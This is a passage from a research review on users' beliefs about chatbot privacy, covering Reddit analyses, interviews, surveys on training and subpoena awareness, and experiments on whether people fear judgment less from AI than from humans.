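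The interviews may also create some of the beliefs they record. Someone who has never thought about what happens after a hotel search will still draw a diagram of it if a researcher asks. To find out what people bring up on their own, we need a setting where no researcher has asked.

### What Reddit users raise unprompted

Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts and comments made between December 2022 and July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum on conversational AI. They trained a classifier on 1,200 hand-labelled posts and used it to find 30,240 posts about security or privacy. They studied 440 of these closely to develop a list of themes, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the whole set by theme. They checked a fresh sample of 100 by hand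 and found that GPT-4o's labels were 98.5 per cent accurate.

About 1.2 per cent of all posts concerned security or privacy, though the classifier that sorted them makes mistakes. People can also hold a belief for years without posting about it. Still, the subject seems to come up much less often in ordinary discussion than an hour-long interview about it would suggest.

Of those posts, 43.7 per cent concerned what data platforms collect, 28.9 per cent security, 22.5 per cent how platforms use the data and 9.5 per cent retention. A post could fall under several themes. The dataset ends five months after OpenAI announced saved memory, so it is a weak check on the interviews about memory, but a better check on beliefs about reviewers, deletion and training.

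Ali and colleagues compared many of the concerns with platform documents and earlier research, and sorted them into valid concerns, problems since resolved and misconceptions. The table adds information from the providers' more recent documents.

| Belief in the posts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or contractors may read chats | True | OpenAI and Google both permit it |
| The government can obtain chats | True | Courts can order a provider to hand over records |
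| Deleting a chat only hides it | Partly true | OpenAI says it deletes chats within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified data and for security or legal reasons |
| The model learns from chats and may repeat them to strangers | Partly true | Training is on by default and models can reproduce training data, but there are few documented leaks of private chats |
| The provider sells chats to advertisers | False, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI says it neither sells users' data nor shares conversations with advertisers, though chats can now affect which advertisements people see |
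| ChatGPT reads a phone's GPS without permission | False, as far as anyone has shown | Ali and colleagues found nothing to support it |
| Opting out of training means losing other features | False for ChatGPT when the researchers checked | They found no difference between accounts, although OpenAI had once tied chat history to training |
| ChatGPT takes users' ideas and registers them as trademarks | False, as far as anyone has shown | The user who raised it offered only a suspicion |

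The theory that assistants track users by GPS resembles the older theory that phones listen to their owners. One user reported that ChatGPT named their town although they had never told it where they lived. They may well have been right that it knew roughly where they were, but a service can estimate a town without GPS. Google, for example, says Gemini uses a person's general area, which it takes from their device, internet address or saved home and work addresses.

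Other theories became more or less accurate as the products changed. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in early 2023, one user predicted that advertising would follow. ChatGPT had no advertisements then, but it does now. The complaint that users had to give up their chat history to avoid training is no longer accurate.

The volume of posts also followed the news. Discussion of personal data and platform security rose in March 2023, when a bug showed people the titles of other users' conversations, and posts about European data protection law peaked around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The percentages therefore partly reflect which events made the news in those 20 months. Reddit users are also self-selected, and those who post about privacy even more so. The study covers 18,851 Reddit users, so it can show which concerns dominated this forum, but not how common they were among ChatGPT's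 users.

Ali and colleagues also describe four attitudes but don't estimate how common each was. Cautious users removed names from their text, in one case with a program written for the purpose, or ran open models on their own computers. Inquisitive users asked other people for advice, and some asked ChatGPT whether it had deleted their history. A few believed it when it said it had, although such answers are poor evidence of deletion. Dismissive users thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and one would happily have shared everything to improve the bot.

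Resigned users often agreed with cautious users that companies collect a great deal of data, but they kept sharing information. One wrote that anyone with a phone was already having their data harvested. Telling such a person that reviewers may read their chats would probably have little effect, but showing them a privacy setting that works might change what they disclose.

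## Interviews with people who confide in assistants

Researchers have interviewed people about what they told an assistant about their loneliness, depression or sexual health, and what they chose to leave out. The participants in Wang and colleagues' hotel-search study, by contrast, used invented details, so they risked none of their own information. The four main studies in this section rely on participants' accounts of their own behaviour, which the researchers did not check against chat logs.

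### Trusting the companion but not the company

Chiu and Foote interviewed their 15 companion users in February and March 2025, for 30 minutes to an hour each. They recruited participants through a paid research panel and a Reddit forum for Replika, which ten of the participants used as their main app. Participants were aged 18 to 44 and had used a companion app within the past three months. Most had confided in one, but the researchers also included a few who said they had never shared anything private.

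Many participants told their companion more as time went on, as social penetration theory predicts. One started with basic facts and shared more as the app came to seem more human. Another was more careful with ChatGPT, describing it as "the very intelligent box that I put information into".

Several interviewees worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. People with this worry have good reason to avoid using temporary chats or deleting conversations, even if they distrust the company.

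Attitudes to the companies varied. One participant had studied the privacy rules before starting, another was confident that the provider would use their data wisely, and a third didn't think their data mattered enough to worry about. Even so, many participants held back details that could identify them, such as photos, full names and social security numbers. One felt safe sharing any text because they thought a company could trace a face but not text, though text can identify people too.

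### Mistaken belief in professional confidentiality

Therapists must legally keep what their clients say confidential, with exceptions such as warning someone in danger. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) also protects health information, but it applies only to certain healthcare organisations and their business associates, so it does not cover most general-purpose chatbots.

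For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024 who used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. The recruitment materials did not mention privacy, and the interviewers brought it up only after asking how and why people used the chatbot. About half said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Participants tended to feel comfortable telling a chatbot what they would tell a therapist, and some preferred the chatbot because they felt it wouldn't judge them.

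Seven of the 21 believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected these conversations. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have the relevant laws, "like HIPAA". A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists assumed that the terms she had clicked to accept for ChatGPT included something similar. Another man expected chatbots to follow the same laws as counsellors because the information was just as sensitive. Some of these participants may have been less mistaken than they sound, because words like "should" and "expect" can describe what people think is right as well as what they think is true.

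Thirteen people in the same group also feared that employers, insurers or other third parties would get hold of their chats, and five feared hackers. People who worried about hackers often left out identifying details, but worry about employers and insurers seldom led to precautions.

Kwesi and colleagues attribute this to what they call "intangible vulnerability". People know that what they disclose about their emotions is personal, but struggle to imagine how anyone could exploit it. One man had told his chatbot about struggles with his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with. But his fear about hacking was that someone would get his credit card or information about his children's school.

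### Why fear of outsiders varies

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 UK adults for about an hour each. All had used assistants for mental health support and had been in therapy, and all said that a professional had diagnosed them with a condition such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

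The researchers were struck that participants "did not discuss privacy in detail", even though some had told an assistant things they had kept from their therapists. The researchers suggest that many people don't know their rights to medical confidentiality. But the participants' accounts suggest that they held back out of shame. One man said he knew he could tell his therapist but didn't feel able to, whereas he knew ChatGPT wouldn't judge him. Another found sexual anxiety easier to discuss with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Confidentiality rules would not have helped either of them, because they were embarrassed to tell the professional.

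Participants talked a little about privacy. One removed identifying details from documents before sharing them, and another said people should tell ChatGPT only what is socially acceptable. But some wanted their information shared with others. One woman thought it would help if ChatGPT could tell her therapist what she was really thinking.

The fear was much stronger in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, by Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people, aged 22 to 45, who had asked general-purpose chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. States have been free to ban abortion since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. Half the participants lived in states with a ban and half in states where abortion was legal.

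Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health in general, but 12 felt differently about abortion. Six recognised that the authorities could subpoena their chats, legally requiring the company to hand them over. Nine worried about government surveillance, including that a system might flag a conversation because of certain words or the user's location.

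In states with an abortion ban, two participants had asked or would ask a chatbot about it, while six avoided asking mainly because of the legal risk. In the other states, five had asked or would ask and four would not.

The fear that conversations could be subpoenaed is well founded. It is harder to assess the fear that they will be flagged, because Kaleva and colleagues say there is no evidence that popular chatbots proactively surveil users, yet providers do flag some conversations and can refer some to the police.

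Part of the contrast between the British and American groups probably comes from the questions. Kaleva and colleagues asked at length about data collection, deletion, privacy law and abortion, and whether participants had ever held back a question over privacy. Purohit and Heuer gave privacy as one of several examples when asking about the limits of people's use. Kwesi and colleagues also interviewed people about mental health, but spent much of the interview on privacy and heard many worries. The researchers in the reproductive health study had also chosen participants so that half were fairly concerned about how AI tools handle data.

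But the questions can't easily explain why the same people were relaxed about most topics and afraid to ask about abortion. A generally anxious temperament doesn't explain the difference between states either. Before the interviews, participants rated how concerned they were about how AI tools handle data, from 0 to 10. Those in states with an abortion ban were less concerned on average (4.0, compared with 5.9 for the others), yet more of them avoided asking about abortion. With nine people in each group, this is only suggestive, but it points to the law as the main cause.

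These participants could say who might want their chats, why, and how they would get them. Many compared the risk to controversies over period-tracking apps or to police requests for suspects' search histories. The British participants described no similar way that a chat about depression could lead to punishment. Some of them also needed help urgently, including a woman who had been told to expect a wait of at least four months for professional support. Seven of the Americans using chatbots for mental health said immediate relief outweighed possible harm later, and the British participants may have made the same trade-off.

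### Wording, warmth or subject

People might believe their chats are confidential because of the wording of the provider's documents, the warmth of the replies, or the subject they are discussing. The wording is an unlikely source, since 13 of the 21 people in the American mental health study said they never read privacy policies. But the existence of a policy may be enough to reassure people. Kwesi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Turow in which 75 per cent of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies.

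Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants mistook a chatbot's human-like empathy for human-like accountability. But none of the three people quoted above on legal protection mentioned empathy. In the reproductive health study, ten of the 18 participants valued chatbots for being compassionate, non-judgemental and private, while 13 either knew of no privacy regulations for chatbots or had little confidence in them. At least five people were therefore in both groups. Users of companion apps, which are designed to be warm, were still wary of the companies that run them.

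Warmth may lead people to say more without changing what they believe about confidentiality. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 US users between June and August 2025. Most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but they said its helpfulness and detailed understanding of their situation led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. All 21 had perceived empathy from a chatbot at some point, so the study can't show how people who perceive none behave.

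The subject of the conversation seems to best explain the mistaken belief that chats are legally protected. The man who expected chatbots to follow the same laws as counsellors said this was because health information is sensitive, as we would expect if people carry over norms from a familiar setting. But most people in the study of reproductive health, also a health subject, did not count on legal protection, which may be because of news about period-tracking apps. To separate these explanations, researchers could give people warm or cold replies to the same question, vary the subject, and then ask who could legally obtain the chat.

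How people start confiding may also matter. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 US users of assistants for emotional support over six months, using interviews, diaries and focus groups. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. Someone who drifts from drafting emails to discussing their marriage has no moment to ask who else can read the conversation comparable to that of a new therapy client, who may have to sign confidentiality papers before saying anything personal.

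### How people protect themselves

Fifteen of the 18 people in the reproductive health study withheld information from chatbots. In the study of 21 Americans using chatbots for mental health, 10 took some precaution. Of the other 11, five thought precautions were pointless, and five (possibly including some of the same people) hoped their data would help others. The table lists the main tactics and what each leaves exposed.

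| Tactic | Studies reporting it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out names, dates or places | All four | The account details, and a story that may identify the person |
| Telling the story as fiction | Kwesi and colleagues | The account details and everything in the story |
| Asking a general question | Kaleva and colleagues | The account details and the topic |
| Using a fake name, another email address or a separate account | Chiu and Foote; Kaleva and colleagues | The text, and often the internet address and device |
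| Private browsing or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's internet address | Kwesi and colleagues; Kaleva and colleagues | The text, and the account if the user signs in |
| Turning off training or memory | Kwesi and colleagues; Kaleva and colleagues | The provider's logs, which staff may still read for safety or legal reasons |
| Deleting chats | Kaleva and colleagues | Copies that the provider keeps under its exceptions |

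A woman aged between 65 and 74 asked the chatbot to tell her a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, and then discussed her own problems through the character, much as people say they are "asking for a friend". She said this made it feel almost as if the story weren't about her. The character was about her age and had her problems, so the fiction probably eased her embarrassment more than it protected her privacy.

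Some people also combined tactics in ways that weakened them. One companion user gave a fake name but was comfortable sharing photos. In the reproductive health study, the participant who took the most thorough precautions lived in Virginia, where abortion was legal, and used a separate account, private browsing and a VPN to ask about period cramps. This participant and one other, both with technical backgrounds, were the only people in the study who considered every topic in sexual and reproductive health too sensitive for a chatbot.

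Only three of the 18 interviewees had actively used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. Six had deleted chats, and 15 believed that the company would probably keep copies anyway. Some thought they could delete their data by closing the browser or telling the chatbot to delete it, but neither reliably removes the provider's records.

Leaving things out also limits the help people get. One woman accepted that she got only general information because that was all she gave. Another wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, because she didn't want to share that.

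Precautions can also lead people to reveal more. The ten people in the mental health study who took precautions said this made them far more comfortable making emotional disclosures. Kwesi and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that people disclose more when they feel in control. Someone who leaves out their name may then describe their job, divorce and breakdown in enough detail for a colleague to recognise them.

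## Surveys of beliefs, worries and reported caution

Some people in interview studies think that medical confidentiality covers ChatGPT, or that telling a chatbot to delete something deletes it. Surveys can estimate how common such beliefs are, and whether people who worry more also share less, but most surveys recruit people who already use assistants. According to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), a news report on research by the polling organisation Pew, about half of US adults say they never use AI chatbots. Non-users most often gave lack of interest as a major reason (60 per cent), but privacy worries also kept many away. Surveys of users therefore miss the most cautious people, who decided not to start using chatbots.

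### How many people know what providers do

In the summer of 2024, 54 per cent of regular chatbot users in the UK did not know that providers could use their data to improve a model, 36 per cent knew, and the rest did not believe that it happened. Fourteen per cent knew that they could opt out of training, and 76 per cent were unsure. These figures come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which reports a survey of 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert found them by screening 3,270 adults chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

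*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and 76 per cent had heard of companies training models on users' chats. Much of the difference probably comes from the question, which described the practice and asked whether people had heard of it before, making it easy to say yes. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants had only a vague idea that companies use data to improve their products.

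The same researchers showed people a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they turned training off. Only 54 per cent chose the right answer, that their data would stay out of future training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10 per cent thought the company would carry on training on their data regardless. Asked about deleting chats, 43 per cent expected the model to lose what it had learned from those chats within days. Someone who believes this might share a secret, delete the chat and wrongly assume that no trained model could still contain it.

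DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August 2026, covered 1,944 US adults from an online panel, including people who don't use AI. Of these, 53 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 per cent knew that courts or the police could subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and promotes its own chat service, Duck.ai, alongside the results, so it benefits if readers think people are badly informed. But its figure on training is fairly close to Grosse and Ebert's, which makes it easier to believe.

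Many people seem to have no belief about who can see their chats until someone asks, and then they guess correctly. Among Malki's participants, 46 per cent had heard of the authorities using someone's chats as evidence, but 93 per cent thought it possible after reading a description. Similarly, 40 per cent had heard of staff reading chats, and 91 per cent thought it possible. So the figure on subpoenas does not mean that three-quarters of Americans think the police can't get their chats. If people form these beliefs only when asked, their survey answers are a poor guide to what they have in mind while typing.

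### What bothers people, and which sharing they accept

People can know about training without minding it. In the same UK survey, 74 per cent of respondents were at most slightly concerned about it, making it the least worrying of ten scenarios. Respondents worried far more about a cyberattack that exposed chats along with names and email addresses (63 per cent were quite or very concerned) and about credit agencies buying predictions based on someone's budgeting chats (59 per cent).

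DuckDuckGo, by contrast, found that 58 per cent of its respondents were uncomfortable with training. The two samples came from different countries, and only one included non-users. The questions also differed. A person can be uncomfortable with a practice but only slightly concerned about it, and training may seem mild in a list that also includes a chatbot tricking someone into revealing their bank details.

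In the US survey by Tran and colleagues, most people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive rather than highly sensitive. On average, participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts or phone calls.

They also rated their willingness to share data with chatbots from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. In return for more personal answers, they were fairly willing to give chatbots access to their chat history (63 on average), but not to their search history (35), device (21) or email (17). Offering the $200-a-month subscription raised the average for email only to 25. Their willingness to share chat history may not mean much, because the provider already has it. They were lukewarm about letting their chats improve search results (48) and opposed to letting the chats make their social media posts more popular (27).

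People were even less happy about outsiders receiving their chats. Across all of Tran and colleagues' scenarios, the average appropriateness rating was 38 out of 100. Safeguards changed the rating only slightly, if at all. Collecting chats without telling people lowered it by about four points compared with asking for consent, leaving in identifying details lowered it by two, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by a little over one. Ratings were about the same whether people were told about the collection or asked for consent.

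The estimated rating was only 41 even when all the safeguards were in place and a US hospital received the chats to improve people's experience of AI. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people may object to any sharing of their chats. But each participant rated 30 scenarios, and by the later ones some may have stopped noticing details such as whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurer, which would shrink all the differences in ratings.

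### Whether worried people hold back

In the UK survey, Malki and colleagues listed eight things people might do to protect their privacy, and the average participant had done 1.4 of them. The most common were deleting chats (31 per cent) and removing sensitive details from prompts (27 per cent). Only 7 per cent had opted out of training, which is unsurprising given that 71 per cent did not know they could and most were not very concerned about training.

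*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 US users recruited through social media and friends. About 61 per cent were uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots, and 41 per cent said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. People often intend to change a setting but never do, so these users may not be more careful in practice than the British users.

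These averages don't show whether the people who worry are the ones who hold back. Grosse and Ebert found some evidence of this link in the workplace, where answers to one of their questions about concern predicted whether people regularly edited sensitive details out of their prompts. In leisure time, concern did not predict editing, and nothing they measured predicted how much sensitive information people shared. Perhaps people are more careful at work because the secrets belong to clients and an employer could punish a leak. Among the 18 people who used assistants for emotional support in the study by Vecchione and colleagues, those who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful.

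The best sample is in *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,388 adults from a panel based on a random sample of Dutch households. Each person read two scenarios about consulting a chatbot for a health condition, one easier to discuss than the other. The conditions ranged from anaemia to an eating disorder.

On average, people rated their willingness to share personal information at 2.61 out of 5. They were more willing if they saw more benefits in using the chatbot and less willing if they saw more risks, but the benefits mattered more. Among people who saw the same risks, those who scored one standard deviation higher on benefits were typically 0.46 standard deviations more willing to share. The equivalent figure for risks was −0.18, so worry was only weakly linked to restraint. The link with privacy worries could be stronger, because the researchers took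 their ten risks from a general list of the harms of language models, and only one of the ten was about leaks of private information.

The sensitivity of the condition had no detectable effect on participants' willingness. An embarrassing condition gives people a reason to prefer a machine to a doctor, but also a reason to worry about leaving a record, and these may roughly cancel out. But many participants had never had the condition they read about, and people who only imagine having an eating disorder don't feel the shame of someone who has one.

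All these surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether worry makes people careful. Someone who worries about leaks might start leaving their name out of every prompt and then stop worrying. If enough people do this, a survey will show that careful people worry no more than careless ones, even though worry made the first group careful.

Other differences between people can create a link between two survey answers even when neither affects the other. The Dutch participants who had never used a chatbot saw fewer benefits and were less willing to share, so familiarity could explain part of the link between perceived benefits and willingness to share. When Beets and colleagues accounted for this and other characteristics, the figure for that link fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

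People may also misreport what they do. In the UK survey, 24 per cent said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, but Malki and colleagues cite a UK study in which fewer than 1 per cent of people clicked on such policies. Regular chatbot users may be unusually diligent or count a help page as a policy, but some probably gave the answer that sounded responsible. Others don't notice what they disclose. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone might ask a chatbot "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" without thinking of this as sensitive.

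### Whether disclosing despite worry is a paradox

In Tran's survey of ChatGPT users, 82 per cent rated chats as sensitive and 47 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT, so at least 29 per cent did both. People can consider information sensitive and still share it with some others, as they do with doctors, so this overlap may only look like a "privacy paradox", the term researchers use when people say they are worried about privacy but do little to protect it.

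In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 14 per cent of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, yet 32 per cent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The company describes these as things that people "keep from other people", but the figure would also include a woman who told her sister and a chatbot about a miscarriage and kept it from her colleagues. She may distrust the provider and still find it less awkward for the provider to know than for her colleagues to know.

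The wording of a question can also make people look inconsistent. The three surveys below asked about health information in different ways.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT | 47% |
| Malki and colleagues | At least slightly willing to share health and medical history with a chatbot if it was relevant to the task | 79% |
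| Gumusel and colleagues | Hesitant to share medical information with a chatbot | 70% |

One person could truthfully say that they are reluctant to share their medical history in general, that they would share it to find out whether two medicines are safe to take together, and that they did so last week. Researchers can also confuse hesitancy with willingness. Gumusel and colleagues asked which preferences people were hesitant to share, but then described the 35 per cent who ticked "favorite family member" as willing to share it.

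Another possibility is that people share personal information because they think the help they get is worth it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, although people who found it useless may have stopped using them.

The trade is fair, though, only if people know roughly what they are giving up. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey of 846 Chinese adults, many of whom disclosed personal information to chatbots despite strong privacy concerns. They did so partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it would stay confidential. The British users who expected deletion to remove what the model had learned also misunderstood what they were giving up.

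Other people, like some of the Reddit users, share because they are resigned. One British participant said, "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Malki and colleagues found that 14 of the 151 people who gave usable answers expressed cynicism or distrust towards providers, which made some of them more careful.

On this evidence, plain inconsistency is the weakest explanation for the paradox. Much of the gap between worry and behaviour comes from comparing a general attitude with a specific request for help. Much of the rest looks like a sensible trade-off by people poorly informed about the risks.

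### Politeness as insurance

Some people say they are polite to AI in case it one day holds rudeness against them. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the UK. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, an article on Future's site TechRadar, reports that about 70 per cent of AI users said they were polite to it, and 12 per cent were polite because they feared a robot uprising. The article describes the 12 per cent as a share of all respondents, but its figures show that it is a share of AI users. About half the sample used AI, so roughly 60 people gave this reason.

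Some of the 60 were surely joking. TechRadar reports only two reasons for being polite, that it is the nice or right thing to do and that there might be an uprising, and the shares in each country add up to 100 per cent. If people had no other options, someone who says "please" to get better answers had to choose one of these, and may well have chosen the uprising as a joke.

Even a sincere answer wouldn't show that someone expects an uprising. Typing "please" takes almost no effort, so it could be worth doing even for someone who puts the chance at one in a million. To seriously fear judgment, they would also have to believe that the machines will have records of who was rude, and will care. But the share who expect an uprising could also be higher than 12 per cent, because people who chose "nice" might half expect one too.

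Researchers could learn more by comparing how polite people are in chats they think will be saved and in chats they think the provider will delete. Someone who really expects a future machine to read the records should be politer in the saved chats, while someone who is joking, or who says "please" out of habit, should be equally polite in both.

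## Experiments on the fear of being judged

Many people who confide in assistants have told interviewers that a machine won't judge them. Experimenters can test the effect of this belief by keeping the conversation the same and changing only who people think is listening. The best-known early example is a 2014 study from the University of Southern California, in which people talked to SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She asked where they were from, then how well they slept, and finally what they were most proud of.

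In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, SimSensei. They told others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person chose SimSensei's lines in some sessions and software chose them in others.

Afterwards, participants rated statements about their fear of negative evaluation, such as being afraid that the interviewer noticed their shortcomings. Total scores averaged 16.5 among those who believed they had talked to a computer and 18.6 among those who believed a human was operating it. The first group also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how much people describe themselves too favourably. Who actually ran SimSensei made no detectable difference to either score. The researchers reported a difference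 in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their test result implies only about 0.4.

The researchers recruited 239 people and kept 154, excluding the others mainly for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The result therefore applies to people who believed the story, who may be less suspicious than most.

These scores measure how people felt, and people can feel at ease without disclosing more. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* covers a journal article that Lucas led, apparently on the same experiment. The experiment it describes also used outside observers and an analysis of facial expressions. People were more open when they thought only the computer was listening.

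The experiment can't distinguish fear of the operator's opinion from fear that she would tell others. One participant complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there", but either fear could explain this.

### Less fear of machines

Raveendhran and Foulk ran six studies with 3,341 participants in all, and three of the studies measured fear of negative evaluation. In one of those three, 600 people imagined they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived late because of roadworks. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote a message describing what had happened. Half believed the message was going to a coworker and half to an AI system, and everyone heard the same recorded supportive reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear averaged 3.45 among people writing to the coworker and 3.00 among those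 writing to the AI.

A coworker can gossip, so the next study, with 1,099 people, added a stranger who worked on a support hotline. Fear of being judged averaged 3.21 with the coworker, 3.12 with the stranger and 2.80 with the AI, with no detectable difference between the coworker and the stranger. The stranger had no one at the bookshop to gossip to, so this study, unlike the one with SimSensei, suggests that people mainly feared the listener's opinion of them.

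In the third study, 448 people described an unpleasant encounter from their own lives, such as an argument with a neighbour. They received one reply, either from another participant or from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Fear of being judged was again lower with the AI (1.39 versus 1.74), but both figures are close to the bottom of the scale, so people describing this kind of encounter don't seem to fear judgment much from either. They also felt no better overall after support from the AI than after support from a person.

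The paper appeared in September 2026, but the two bookshop studies took place in 2021, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. In a more recent pilot study, from February 2025, participants rated how far they expected humans and AI systems to be able to judge people negatively. Humans averaged 6.2 out of 7 and AI 3.8, just below the middle of the scale. Participants thought AI much less likely than humans to judge them, but many did not rule it out.

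### Trading competence against judgment

A person with an embarrassing problem may want the best adviser available but also want no one to know about it. Eric So of MIT, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, studied how people weigh these two wishes. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three of their experiments.

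In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and others that it was frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain the problem to a human adviser rather than an AI, except when the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent each adviser was said to be. Preferences shifted towards the AI if the problem was shameful enough, such as being caught exaggerating one's qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough.

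In this trade-off, a person chooses the AI if *j* > *c*, where *j* is how much more they would mind the human's judgment than the AI's, and *c* is how much more the human's advice is worth to them. Suppose the woman who owes £9,000 thinks a human debt adviser's help is worth £100 more than an assistant's. If she had borrowed the money for medical bills, she might pay only £20 to avoid explaining this to a person, so she would see the adviser. She would pay £150 to avoid explaining the gambling, so she asks the assistant. If she thought the assistant was nearly as good as the adviser, she would use it in both cases.

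Vereckey reports that the combined gap was a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than competence or judgment alone. Participants in these studies consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI assistants. As assistants improve, the competence gap *c* should shrink, and people will prefer the machine even when they are less embarrassed.

The paper, as quoted in Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, argues more broadly that fear of an expert's judgment can suppress "the very disclosure" that would make the advice worth having. Someone who hides their gambling from an excellent adviser may get a worse plan than someone who admits it to a mediocre one.

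In the third experiment, people described a real, embarrassing money or technology problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser. The researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers then scored how directly people admitted the cause, how much detail they gave, and whether they tried to justify themselves. People tried to justify themselves 33 per cent of the time with a human adviser and 15 per cent with an AI.

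This is some of the better evidence that who is listening changes what people write, because the problems were real and people had no reason to excuse themselves except to look better. But Vereckey reports a difference on only one of the three scores, justification, and people can justify themselves while still confessing everything. An excuse can even be useful. If someone tells a debt adviser that they overspent because their hours had been cut, the adviser learns something about their income.

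According to So, the advantage of AI disappears if people think a human will eventually see what they wrote. Someone who knows about human review might therefore be as embarrassed with an assistant as with a person.

### People who choose a human

People disagree widely, which the averages don't show. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Across three studies, with 1,894 people after exclusions, participants expected the human to be more judgmental than the AI, by 0.71 standard deviations. In each study, between 63 and 76 per cent chose the AI.

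People who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgmental than the AI, by 1.17 standard deviations, while people who chose a human expected no difference. Almost all of the average difference in expected judgment therefore came from the two-thirds of people who preferred the AI. Each group thought its own choice would keep the conversation more confidential, and those who chose a human also thought the human would be more supportive.

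Fear of judgment may not have driven the choice. Expected emotional support predicted the choice slightly better than fear of judgment did, and people may also adjust their beliefs to suit a preference they already have. The researchers asked about beliefs and choices in a different order in the first study than in the other two and found the same pattern with both orders, which makes it less likely that the act of choosing produced the beliefs.

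In the second and third studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with a human or an AI, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. People who talked to a human found their partner 1.02 standard deviations less judgmental than they had expected. People who talked to an AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but the difference was half as large.

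This suggests that people overestimate how harshly a stranger will judge them. But the strangers had instructions to be supportive, and Shi and colleagues dropped every conversation in which either side sent fewer than three messages. The results therefore leave out ratings from people whose partner was curt or who were too embarrassed to continue.

After the conversation, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. If people keep choosing AI, their fear of human judgment could last because they don't find out when a human would have been kind.

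### A chatbot that seemed more judgmental than a professional

In four experiments, Raimi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people thought a chatbot was more judgmental than a human mental health professional, although the two sent identical messages. The four researchers had shared the common expectation that a screening chatbot would make it easier for people with mental health problems to come forward, since they often avoid seeking care for fear of being judged. *Judgmental Bot* appeared in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading information systems journal.

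According to Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025), between 290 and 1,105 participants in each experiment watched a conversation between a patient and an agent. The researchers told some participants that the agent was an AI and others that it was human, and kept everything else the same. People who thought the agent more judgmental were less willing to use the service, disclose information to it and follow its recommendations.

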